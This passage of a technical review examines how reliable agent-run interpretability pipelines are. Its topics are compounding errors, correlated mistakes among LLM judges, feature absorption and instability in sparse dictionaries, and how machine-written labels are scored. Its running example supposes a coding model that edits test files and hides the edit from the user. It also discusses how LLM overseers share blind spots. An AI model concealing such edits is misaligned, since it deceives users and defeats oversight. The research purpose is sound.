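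Later evidence from realistic tasks supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, collect several examples, including a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. They warn that task difficulty may explain part of such differences, because a hard task makes both the first error and the next one more likely.

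### When the conclusion can survive a mistake

The product rule gives the chance that every step is right, which equals the chance that the conclusion is right only if the conclusion depends on every step. If each step is 90% likely to be right and the conclusion depends on only five of ten steps, that chance is 59%, not 35%. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about long texts. They cite studies in which only about 5 to 10% of tokens really depended on distant context, so counting every token as a step that might ruin the text exaggerates the risk.

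Parallel paths also make a conclusion more reliable. If two paths support the same conclusion, and each has three independent steps that are right 90% of the time, then each path holds 73% of the time and at least one holds 93% of the time. A single chain of all six steps would hold only 53% of the time. The Michael Jordan graph has this parallel structure. The benefit applies only to claims that either path would support, so an account that says the model uses both paths still needs both to be right. The benefit is also smaller if both paths rely on the same faulty dictionary.

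Occasionally two errors cancel. If one feature suppresses a second, and the second suppresses a third, then activating the first raises the third by weakening the second. An agent that misread both links as promoting would still report correctly that the first feature raises the third, but it would be wrong about the mechanism and would predict the wrong result for an experiment on the second feature.

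A later step may also repair an earlier mistake. If the agent finds and corrects half of the errors at each step, the reliability of a step rises from 90% to 95%, and the chance that all five end up right rises from 59% to 77%. Over long runs, recovery can matter more than the original error rate. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which a clean run has a 3% chance per step of developing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming an irreversible failure. About 10% of runs avoid failure for 100 steps without recovery, compared with about 60% when a run has a 25% chance per step of recovering from an error.

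Real agents often miss their chance to recover. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because the sample included only failed runs, it can't show how often agents recover. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents that had already recovered from one error in a run recovered unaided from 56.8% of later errors, and from 76.0% when the later error was of the same type. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. An experiment on the model under study would supply outside feedback that rereading the labels would not.

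Finally, a conclusion can be right even when the steps behind it are wrong. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* tested an agent on explaining small transformers whose circuits were already known. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent described the whole task correctly for 83% of the circuits, but its descriptions of individual components scored only 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two scores are not strictly comparable, but the gap is unsurprising because the agent also had examples of each circuit's inputs and outputs and could often have worked out the task from those.

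An agent studying the coding model could do the same. It might read the conversation, guess that the model hid the edit on purpose, and be right without learning anything from the graph. If such a guess is right 30% of the time, a five-step chain with a 59% chance of being sound yields a right conclusion 71% of the time. The extra 12 points come from guessing rather than circuit analysis, so they don't help a developer who could read the same conversation.

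### What a check is worth

The earlier example of 100 accounts showed how much depends on the pass rate of wrong ones. In terms of odds (the chance that an account is right divided by the chance that it is wrong), the general rule for an account that passes is

odds after = odds before × (pass rate of right accounts / pass rate of wrong accounts).

Suppose that 30% of an agent's accounts are right and that a reviewer checks whether each one is coherent. Coherence is easy to achieve, so suppose that 95% of right accounts pass and 60% of wrong ones do too. Out of 1,000 accounts, 285 right ones and 420 wrong ones pass, so 40% of the accounts that pass are right. A failed check is more informative, since only 5% of the accounts that fail are right. If the reviewer instead used an intervention test that 90% of right accounts and 10% of wrong ones pass, 79% of the accounts that pass would be right.

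A second coherence check would raise the 40% to 52% if the two reviewers were misled by different accounts, but the figure would stay near 40% if the same wrong accounts misled both. The value of extra reviewers therefore depends on how often they make the same mistakes, which researchers have measured for language models.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different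 companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their measure adjusts for accuracy, because two good models will agree on many questions simply by being right. It takes how much two models agree beyond what unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and divides that by the maximum possible excess. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. A language model that reviews an agent's accounts may therefore be too lenient if the agent runs on a similar model.

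Studies from 2026 convert such correlations into an effective number of judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their combined votes are about as informative as those of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. However many judges join, the result stays below 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied judges that choose the better of two responses, and *SynthAVE* (2026) covers judges of product data for online shops.

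| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, each with 2 prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Unanimity was much weaker evidence than it appeared. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The panel was no better than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the same problem with 15 models. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. The panel in *SynthAVE*, however, did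 better than each of its members.

Running the same model several times is a common alternative. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a design that relies on voting, assumes that errors are independent across runs with different random seeds. Arbuzov and colleagues likewise argue that errors vary from sample to sample, which would explain why voting often helps. Voting can remove random errors, but not a misconception that recurs in every run. Even separate training runs do not guarantee independent errors. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in their random seed, and the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, although a panel that mixed strong and weak models was slightly less accurate than the three leading models in the table.

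All these studies concern models that answer the same question, so they are directly relevant to plans to have several language models review one account. They are much less informative about how a labelling error relates to a grouping error, because labelling and grouping involve different questions, even if one model does both.

### Picking the best of many runs

Because agents are cheap to run, researchers may be tempted to run one many times and report only the best result. Whether this does harm again depends on whether the errors share causes. Suppose each of ten runs independently has a 30% chance of producing a right account, and each account is given the intervention test that 90% of right accounts and 10% of wrong ones pass. Choosing at random among the accounts that pass does no harm here, because the chosen account is right 79% of the time, the same as a passing account from a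 single run.

Now suppose that the runs succeed or fail together. For 30% of prompts, every run gives a right account. For the other 70%, the dictionary lacks a crucial feature, so every run gives a wrong one. The wrong accounts differ in detail, and each has a separate 10% chance of passing the test, so the probability that at least one of the ten passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. When the accounts are right, at least one almost always passes. The chance that a reported account is right is therefore 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.65) ≈ 40%, which means that selecting from ten runs has made a strong test no more reliable than the coherence check.

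The agent could avoid most of this loss by reporting how many runs passed. In this example, about nine in ten runs would pass if the accounts were right, and about one in ten if they were wrong. Picking the account with the highest plausibility score is riskier, because more runs give the agent more chances to produce a persuasive mistake.

### Measuring a real pipeline

Nobody seems to have measured how often errors at different steps of a circuit analysis occur together. Researchers could start with the 84 small transformers whose circuits are known, marking each step of the agent's work on each one, and its final account, as right or wrong. If five steps were each right 90% of the time, we would expect about 50 analyses with no mistakes if errors were independent, and about 69 with the 8% shared flaw. Chance would typically change either count by only four or five, so even 84 analyses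 could be enough to distinguish the two cases.

Researchers would need experiments, not just counts, to learn why errors coincide and whether they matter. They could replace the output of one step with the correct answer and measure how much the later steps improve. They could also insert a wrong label and see whether the agent notices it, passes it on, or reaches the same conclusion regardless. If the conclusion stays right after researchers corrupt all the evidence from inside the model, the agent is probably inferring it from the model's inputs and outputs. To test how well the checks work, researchers could submit correct explanations and plausible wrong ones and record how many of each pass, counting every repeated run.

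The agent tested on these transformers receives the circuit in advance, so the experiment would not measure errors from the dictionary, the replacement model or pruning. The pipeline of Arora and colleagues includes the tracing, but people have used it on ordinary models, where nobody knows the correct explanation. Researchers could train transcoders on the transformers with known circuits, then run a complete pipeline and compare its output with those circuits. These transformers are much simpler than production models, so the error rates might not carry over. The experiment could still show whether a faulty dictionary tends to cause errors in every later step at once, as in the shared-cause example, or whether the agent recovers from it.

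## Are the learned features stable enough to build on?

A faulty dictionary can cause errors in several later steps at once. Researchers have described three faults in sparse dictionaries. One concept may split into several features, a general feature may fail to activate on inputs where it should, and a second training run may produce different features. Most of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. Attribution graphs use transcoders, which fewer studies have examined, and some of the results for them are worse.

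### Splitting

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activity, a feature from the smaller one often splits into several narrower ones. For example, "mathematics" may become "algebra" and "geometry". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that represent the first letter of a word in Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. In one dictionary of about 16,000 features, they found one feature for words starting with lowercase "l" and another for capital "L". They don't consider such splits a serious problem, because both features are easy to recognise and the finer division is sometimes more useful.

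Splitting can still change an attribution graph if several of the narrower features are active on the same prompt. Suppose a feature with an influence of 0.08 splits into four with 0.02 each, and pruning removes every feature below 0.03. The concept then disappears from the graph, although its total influence is unchanged.

There may be no correct dictionary size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argued in 2025 that the features of sparse autoencoders are not canonical units, because they vary with the size of the dictionary. Chanin and colleagues describe earlier work in which a second autoencoder, trained on the features of the first, divided an "Einstein" feature into parts including "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". How finely an account divides the model's reasoning therefore depends partly on the dictionary size that people chose before training.

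### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. A general feature appears to represent a concept but does not activate on certain inputs, where a more specific feature represents the concept instead. In the example that gave absorption its name, a "starts with S" feature is active on most words beginning with S but not on "short".

The sparsity penalty causes this. A straightforward description of the word "short" needs two active features, one for the word and one for its first letter, S. Training can lower the penalty by building the letter into the "short" feature and switching off the "starts with S" feature whenever that word appears.

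Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the penalty without harming the reconstruction. Let f₁ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and f₂ its direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. An ordinary S-word produces the activation f₁, and "short" produces f₁ + f₂. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The general feature responds to f₁ − δf₂ and writes f₁. The specific feature responds to f₂ and writes f₂ + δf₁.

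| Input | General feature's activation | Specific feature's activation | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another S-word | 1 | 0 | f₁ |
| "short" | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂ |

The reconstruction is perfect whatever the value of δ, but the activations on "short" add up to 2 − δ. If "short" makes up a share p of the inputs and other S-words a share q, the average penalty is

p(2 − δ) + q.

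With p = 5% and q = 20%, the penalty falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with complete absorption. Many training methods also require each feature to write a vector of length 1. Under that constraint, the total on "short" still falls, but from 2 to about 1.41 instead of 1. When Chanin and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on artificial data with these frequencies, it learned the absorbed solution. Weaker absorption appeared even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. On inputs with both, the general feature's activation fell to about two thirds of its usual value.

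They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One feature in layer 3 identified words starting with S fairly well but did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word and a simple probe could read its first letter from the model's activations. A feature for variants of "short" activated instead. This feature pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the general feature did, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing it damaged the model's answer far more than removing any other feature. When the researchers first removed the part of it that pointed in the "starts with S" direction, removing the rest had no significant effect.

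Absorption occurred in every sparse autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. The count is conservative because it includes only cases in which the general feature did not activate at all and a single other feature had clearly replaced it. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, extends the measure to partial absorption and to cases where several features together replace the general one.

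The little evidence on transcoders points the other way. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) mention in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that their transcoders showed neither splitting nor absorption by default. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in autoencoders trained on MLP layers, though they suspected that the usual test was poorly suited to these autoencoders. Training any dictionary to trade sparsity against reconstruction should encourage absorption, so if these dictionaries did avoid it, it would be useful to know why.

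### From an absorbed feature to a wrong account

Suppose an agent uses a transcoder with this fault to trace two prompts, one asking for the first letter of "silver" and the other for the first letter of "short". In both cases, the model represents the first letter and then outputs it.

| Stage | "silver" | "short" |
|---|---|---|
| Active feature | "starts with S" | "short" |
| Path in the graph | silver → "starts with S" → output S | short → "short" → output S |
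| Passages used for the label | Many words starting with S | The word "short" in different spellings |
| Supernode | First letter | This particular word |
| Account | The model identifies the first letter | The model has memorised an answer for this word |

The second account is wrong, even though no later step was done carelessly. The "starts with S" feature was inactive, so it has no node, and its influence is attributed to the "short" node. That node's label accurately describes when its feature is active but omits part of what the feature writes, and the agent has no reason to look for the missing part. Error nodes would not reveal the problem either, because absorption can leave the reconstruction perfect.

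An obvious experiment would support the wrong account. Suppressing the "short" feature makes the model less likely to answer S, as the memorisation account predicts. Chanin and colleagues could tell the right account from the wrong one because they already had a probe for "starts with S" and could remove that direction separately. An agent would need to suspect that a concept was missing, and then find a direction for it without using the dictionary.

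In the coding model, a general feature for "the user would object" might stay inactive whenever a feature for edits to test files is active, since users often object to such edits. The graph would then show a path from "edits to test files" to a summary that doesn't mention the edit. An agent could reasonably conclude that the model treated the edit as routine maintenance, and its report would omit the user's likely objection, which is what mattered to the developer.

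### Another training run, other features

Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only the random initialization, to measure how much the learned features depend on it.

The features in a dictionary have no natural order, so the researchers first had to pair up the features of two runs. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which determines what it writes. They compared vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They then used a standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

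For Pythia 160M, a small research model, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, dictionaries of 131,000 features shared only 30%. Comparing more runs matched more features, but only slowly. Among nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the others.

Some of the unshared features had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict quite accurately when the feature would be active. The most similar feature in the other run was active on small groups of characters inside longer words. An agent using the dictionary from that run might have had no feature for these country names, and nothing in its graph would have shown that one was missing.

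The amount of sharing fell as dictionaries grew and as more features were active at once, and it rose with longer training. It was lower for TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k strongest features for each token, than for older designs that penalise the strength of the activations.

### What recurs when individual features do not

The most detailed reply to this result came in June 2026. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders of about 16,000 features each on GPT-2. For each feature in one run, they counted how many other runs contained a feature with a similar decoder vector. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Roughly half of the features were stable (matched in at least 95% of the runs), and about a tenth were unstable (matched in at most 5%). These figures are higher than those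 of Paulo and Belrose, which might be due to differences such as the model, the dictionary size and Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison of decoder vectors alone. Even with ten billion tokens of training, about 8% of the features remained unstable.

Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much the unstable features mattered. They deleted random sets of features from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. They deleted four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features were active less often. Deleting the unstable features made little difference to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, while deleting a quarter as many stable features did much more damage. The unstable features also tended to represent spelling more than meaning. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their machine-written labels, compared with 11% for stable features.

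Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable features rarely recurred across runs, but they lay mostly in a subspace (a set of directions with fewer dimensions than the whole), and the subspace from one run fitted the unstable features of another run well. The runs were somewhat like two surveyors describing positions in the same field, one by distance north and east and the other by distance northeast and northwest. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. They do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

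Finally, they pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After a little more training, this dictionary reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features.

If an account depends mainly on stable features, another training run would probably give the agent much the same features to work with. Pooling can increase the number of stable features, and when individual features are doubtful, an analyst could describe the effect of their whole subspace instead. Analysts may also be able to find out which features to trust without dozens of runs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, predicted stability from six simple statistics of a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method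 ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% when it used only how often each feature was active. The best single predictor was how closely a feature's direction matched those of its nearest neighbours in the dictionary.

Lim and colleagues also found that matched features were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.9. This check matters because a similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so a matched feature might only be a neighbour of the original. The proportion of stable features varied with the settings, from 64% when 64 features were active per token to 3% when 256 were. At the higher setting, most features had almost stopped being active.

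The results give less support to accounts of a model's goals. Unstable features have weak effects when averaged over random sets of features and ordinary text, but an attribution graph selects the features with the most influence on one particular prompt. A feature for "the user would object" would also be rare in ordinary text, and rare features are more often unstable, so pooling might discard it. A recurring subspace doesn't replace the lost feature, because the agent labels individual features and can't identify which concept is present from the fact that two runs cover the same subspace.

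All three studies also kept the training data in the same order in every run. Lim and colleagues think this probably makes features easier to match, so dictionaries from separate projects may have less in common than the dictionaries in these studies.

### Transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a similar test on transcoders. They trained a pair at each of several sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. They then counted the features that had a close match in the other transcoder of the pair, for both the encoder and the decoder.

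| Size of dictionary | Features found in both runs | Share of the dictionary | Share of all activations | Shared features that match a single neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 30% | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 25% | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 22% | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20% | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 14% | 48% |

Making the dictionary 32 times larger barely doubled the number of shared features, which made up less than a third of activations at every size. This fits poorly with the finding that stable features account for most of the effect on the model's output, although a share of activations does not measure that effect.

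In most of these dictionaries, the majority of shared features were close copies of neurons, the units that transcoders were supposed to improve on. The other features often seemed to depend heavily on chance. In TopK transcoders, many had moved only part of the way from their random starting directions. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most of the active features had moved far from theirs, so this result depends on the training method. Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the transcoder and the original layer respond to small changes in their input, and found that nearly all of the agreement came from the features that matched neurons.

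This does less damage in some parts of a graph than in others. In attribution graphs for 12 of 13 public transcoders, features that match neurons made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers. In early layers the share was a third or less, and it fell as pruning became stricter. An analyst could trace neurons directly, since they are part of the model and don't change when someone retrains a dictionary. But neurons are often polysemantic when they are only moderately active, and they can miss narrow concepts. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that detect particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was active on the phrase about 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. In another case, transcoder features combined two to four neurons into a clean feature for "red".

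It is uncertain how far this applies to the graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used a cross-layer transcoder with JumpReLU. Gerasimov and colleagues found JumpReLU autoencoders more stable than TopK ones, which is encouraging. But Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in two small cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. They regard this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't follow the original model's computation.

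### Stable features can still be wrong

Two training runs may agree because both found the model's real features, or because both made the same mistake. Artificial data can distinguish these cases because researchers know the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built activations from 3,200 known features, some common and others rare, and trained four kinds of autoencoder to recover them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but TopK autoencoders recovered 43% of the true features and the other three kinds only 7 to 9%, almost all of them common.

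JumpReLU was one of the kinds that did badly, although it was more stable than TopK on GPT-2. The two experiments used different data, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the most repeatable dictionary could be a less accurate one. Absorption may be a repeatable mistake, since the training objective rewards it in every run.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real models while forcing each decoder vector to stay close to its random starting direction, with a similarity of at least 0.8. These restricted dictionaries did nearly as well as normal ones on the usual tests. Language models could describe their features almost as accurately (0.87 compared with 0.90), and the features were as good for making targeted changes to the model's output about a fact (0.73 compared with 0.72). When they fixed the directions completely, this last score fell to around 0.6, so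 learning the directions does help. They conclude that the usual tests are not enough to validate a dictionary, and leave open whether sparse autoencoders would do well on better tests. They did not test transcoders.

Their artificial features occurred independently, unlike real concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) added correlations and hierarchies and again found that good reconstruction did not guarantee good features. One kind of autoencoder improved its reconstruction by exploiting the noise that arises when features overlap, without learning the true features.

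### Whether two dictionaries lead to the same account

All these studies compare features, and nobody seems to have compared the explanations that agents write from different dictionaries. Different features could still lead to the same explanation. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives a reason to think so, though it compared prompts rather than dictionaries. Its graphs trace how a model represents concepts such as toxicity and sentiment. The outer parts of the graphs varied from prompt to prompt, but the graphs had a common core. The most predictive features appeared in that core 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature would.

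A direct test would train several transcoders for the same model, varying the random seed, the order of the data and the dictionary size. The same agent would then use each transcoder to explain the same prompts. Researchers could compare the explanations by using each one to predict how the model's output would change if they replaced a phrase in the prompt or copied in the residual stream from another prompt. These predictions would be comparable because neither change depends on a dictionary. Comparing the wording of the explanations would be misleading, since "Texas" and "the state containing Dallas" may describe the same step.

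The results would need two baselines. The first is the agreement between accounts from two runs of the agent with the same dictionary. Suppose they agree on 85% of predictions. If accounts from different dictionaries agree on 83%, feature instability hardly matters for these prompts. If they agree on only 60%, much of each account reflects chance in how its dictionary was trained. The second baseline is a dictionary with random directions. If accounts based on it also agree with the others about 80% of the time, the agent is probably working out its explanation from the prompt.

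Even if the dictionaries agreed, they could all share the same mistake, so some of the models should have known circuits. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares trained dictionaries with deliberately damaged ones and with a perfect one built from the true features. An agent could write accounts using each of the three kinds. If its accounts were much more accurate with the perfect dictionary than with the trained ones, better dictionaries would be the priority. If they were equally poor with both, most of the errors would come from the later steps.

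## How accurate are machine-written feature labels?

Even a perfect dictionary would be little use to an analyst if its feature labels were wrong. Machine-written labels score about as well as human ones on the usual tests, but these tests measure different things, so a label can score well on one and badly on another. A label with a good score may also still be wrong in a way that matters to the final account of the circuit.

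### How a label is made

Most labels are based on examples of text where the feature is active. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran two open models on ten million tokens of text and recorded where each sparse autoencoder feature was active. For each feature, Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model from Meta, received 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and described what the passages had in common. Patel and colleagues give their labelling model only five passages, but they also give it the prompt under study.

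This method can fail however capable the labelling model is, because the passages may be too short to show what the feature responds to, or too few to include its less common uses. Newer models may detect subtler patterns, but only in the passages they are given. When Paulo and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Llama, the labels were not much better, and both models' labels scored about as well as a human's.

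### How researchers score labels

The best-known test dates from 2023, when Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2. In their test, called simulation, a language model reads the label and some passages and predicts how active the neuron is on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions p and the true activations t:

r = covariance of p and t / (standard deviation of p × standard deviation of t).

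The correlation between the predictions and the true values is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues introduced tests that require only yes-or-no judgements, including detection and fuzzing, which use at most a fifth as much compute.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues showed that the neurons labelled by GPT-4 lacked causal influence on the concepts named in their labels, according to *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025). A label can describe when a neuron is active without describing how the neuron affects the output. Circuit analysis needs both, because a feature in an attribution graph is an effect of earlier nodes and a cause of later ones.

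Gur-Arieh and colleagues test whether a label describes a feature's effect on the model's output. They amplify the feature while the model continues an open-ended prompt such as "I think", and do the same with two random features. A judge model then reads the label and picks which of the three sets of texts matches it, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Test | What the judge model does | What a good score can hide |
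|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on every token | Mistakes about weak activations |
| Detection | Picks out the passages that activate the feature | Mistakes about which word in the passage matters |
| Fuzzing | Checks whether the highlighted words are the active ones | Mistakes about which contexts matter |
| Output test | Picks out the texts written with the feature amplified | Mistakes about when the feature is active |

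### Passing one test and failing another

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. The feature promotes "war" in social and business contexts, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". The label "business competition" would probably pass an input test and fail an output test, while "war" would do the opposite. An analyst with only the first label would not understand why the feature raised the score of "war" in a graph.

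In experiments on four models, labels written from activating passages did better on the input test, and labels written from a feature's effects did better on the output test, by up to 15 to 30%. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best. Gathering evidence about effects can take very little compute, since one matrix multiplication is enough to estimate which tokens a feature promotes.

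Tests of the same kind can also give the same label very different scores. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information, which was active on "is" in phrases such as "this is needed because". The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the judge recognised the right word once it was highlighted. It scored only 0.43 on detection, slightly worse than guessing, because many sentences contain such verbs without activating the feature. A label about web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the judge had to predict which part of the address activated the feature.

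Across 800 labels, simulation and detection scores had a rank correlation of only 0.44. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 labels. Fuzzing scores agreed best with the human ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

### Why the strongest examples mislead

Labelling models often see only the passages on which a feature is most active. For one feature, these passages were all about buffers, things that separate or protect, and the label described that concept. Passages from the whole range of activations also included "buff" and "Buffy", the television heroine. A label written from this wider sample raised the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95 and the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93.

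A wider sample gave higher scores on average, but it made the label for another feature worse. That feature's strongest examples were clearly about food, often leftovers, and the label written from them scored 0.89 on both tests. When the labelling model was also given weaker examples, its label missed the pattern and vaguely described words near prepositions and articles, scoring 0.57 and 0.54.

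Simulation may not reveal the mistake, because a correlation depends mostly on strong activations. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on two tokens out of 100, 2 on another six, and 0 on the rest. If the label covers only the two strongest tokens, the judge predicts 10 for those two and 0 for everything else. The label misses six of the eight active tokens, yet the correlation is 0.95.

Attribution graphs include features at whatever strength they have on the prompt, and a weakly active feature can still have a large edge if its virtual weight is high. If its label describes only cases where the feature is strongly active, the label may be wrong for the prompt under study even though it is right about most of the passages anyone checked.

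### Labels from a feature's role in the circuit

*ADAG*, the pipeline of Arora and colleagues, replaces the usual activating passages and promoted tokens with measurements from the graphs. It traces MLP neurons directly, without a sparse dictionary. Arora and colleagues argue that the usual examples show too little of a neuron's role because they focus on the words around the place where it is active. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity only in the first three layers.

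They therefore compute an attribution profile for each neuron on each prompt. If m is the neuron's activation and x(i) is the vector for token i, the profile has two parts:

input attribution of token i = x(i) · ∂m/∂x(i)

output contribution to candidate token j = m · ∂logit(j)/∂m

The first part estimates how much of the neuron's activation came from each word of the prompt. The second estimates how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely next token.

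The algorithm also uses the profiles to group neurons. For each pair of neurons, it computes the cosine similarity between their input attributions and between their output contributions, and sets negative values to zero. It then takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities, 2ab / (a + b), and averages it over the prompts on which both neurons appear. Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", with an input similarity of 0.9. If their output similarity is 0.6, the harmonic mean is 0.72. If one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, the output similarity is zero, so the harmonic mean is also zero. An ordinary average would still be 0.45. Finally, the algorithm divides the neurons into groups using spectral clustering, a standard method.

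With 64 groups on prompts about state capitals, almost no pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output. With k-means, a simpler algorithm, 10.3% of pairs did.

A language model, the explainer, next writes 20 descriptions of what activates each group and 20 of what the group promotes. A second model, the simulator, uses each description to predict the profile, and the pipeline keeps the descriptions whose predictions correlate best with the true values. Arora and colleagues compared machine descriptions with a human expert's on eight groups that people had already formed for the Dallas prompt.

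| Group | Input: machine | Input: human | Output: machine | Output: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.941 | 0.784 | 0.946 | 0.610 |
| Texas | 0.871 | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.951 |
| capital | 0.928 | 0.907 | 0.828 | 0.792 |
| location | 0.771 | 0.618 | 0.739 | 0.579 |
| state | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.810 | 0.477 |
| say Austin | 0.437 | 0.665 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| say a capital | 0.797 | 0.853 | 0.727 | 0.518 |
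| say a location | 0.465 | 0.545 | 0.846 | 0.656 |
| Mean | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.648 |

The human and machine descriptions have nearly equal mean input scores, but the human descriptions did better on all three "say" groups, averaging 0.69 against 0.57. On the other five groups, the machine descriptions averaged 0.90 and the human ones 0.83. The lowest machine score, 0.437, was for describing what activates "say Austin", a group that an account of the Dallas prompt would certainly mention. An account might need only the group's effect on the output, but the machine's description of that effect scored just 0.598.

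The comparison also favours the machine. The pipeline chose the best of 20 descriptions using the same score that the table reports, on prompts the explainer had already seen. If 20 equally good descriptions scored around 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of them would typically score about 0.84, then fall back to about 0.65 on new prompts. Scoring the chosen descriptions on prompts not used to write or choose them would show how much of the machine's lead is real.

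### When a short label contradicts the group's effect

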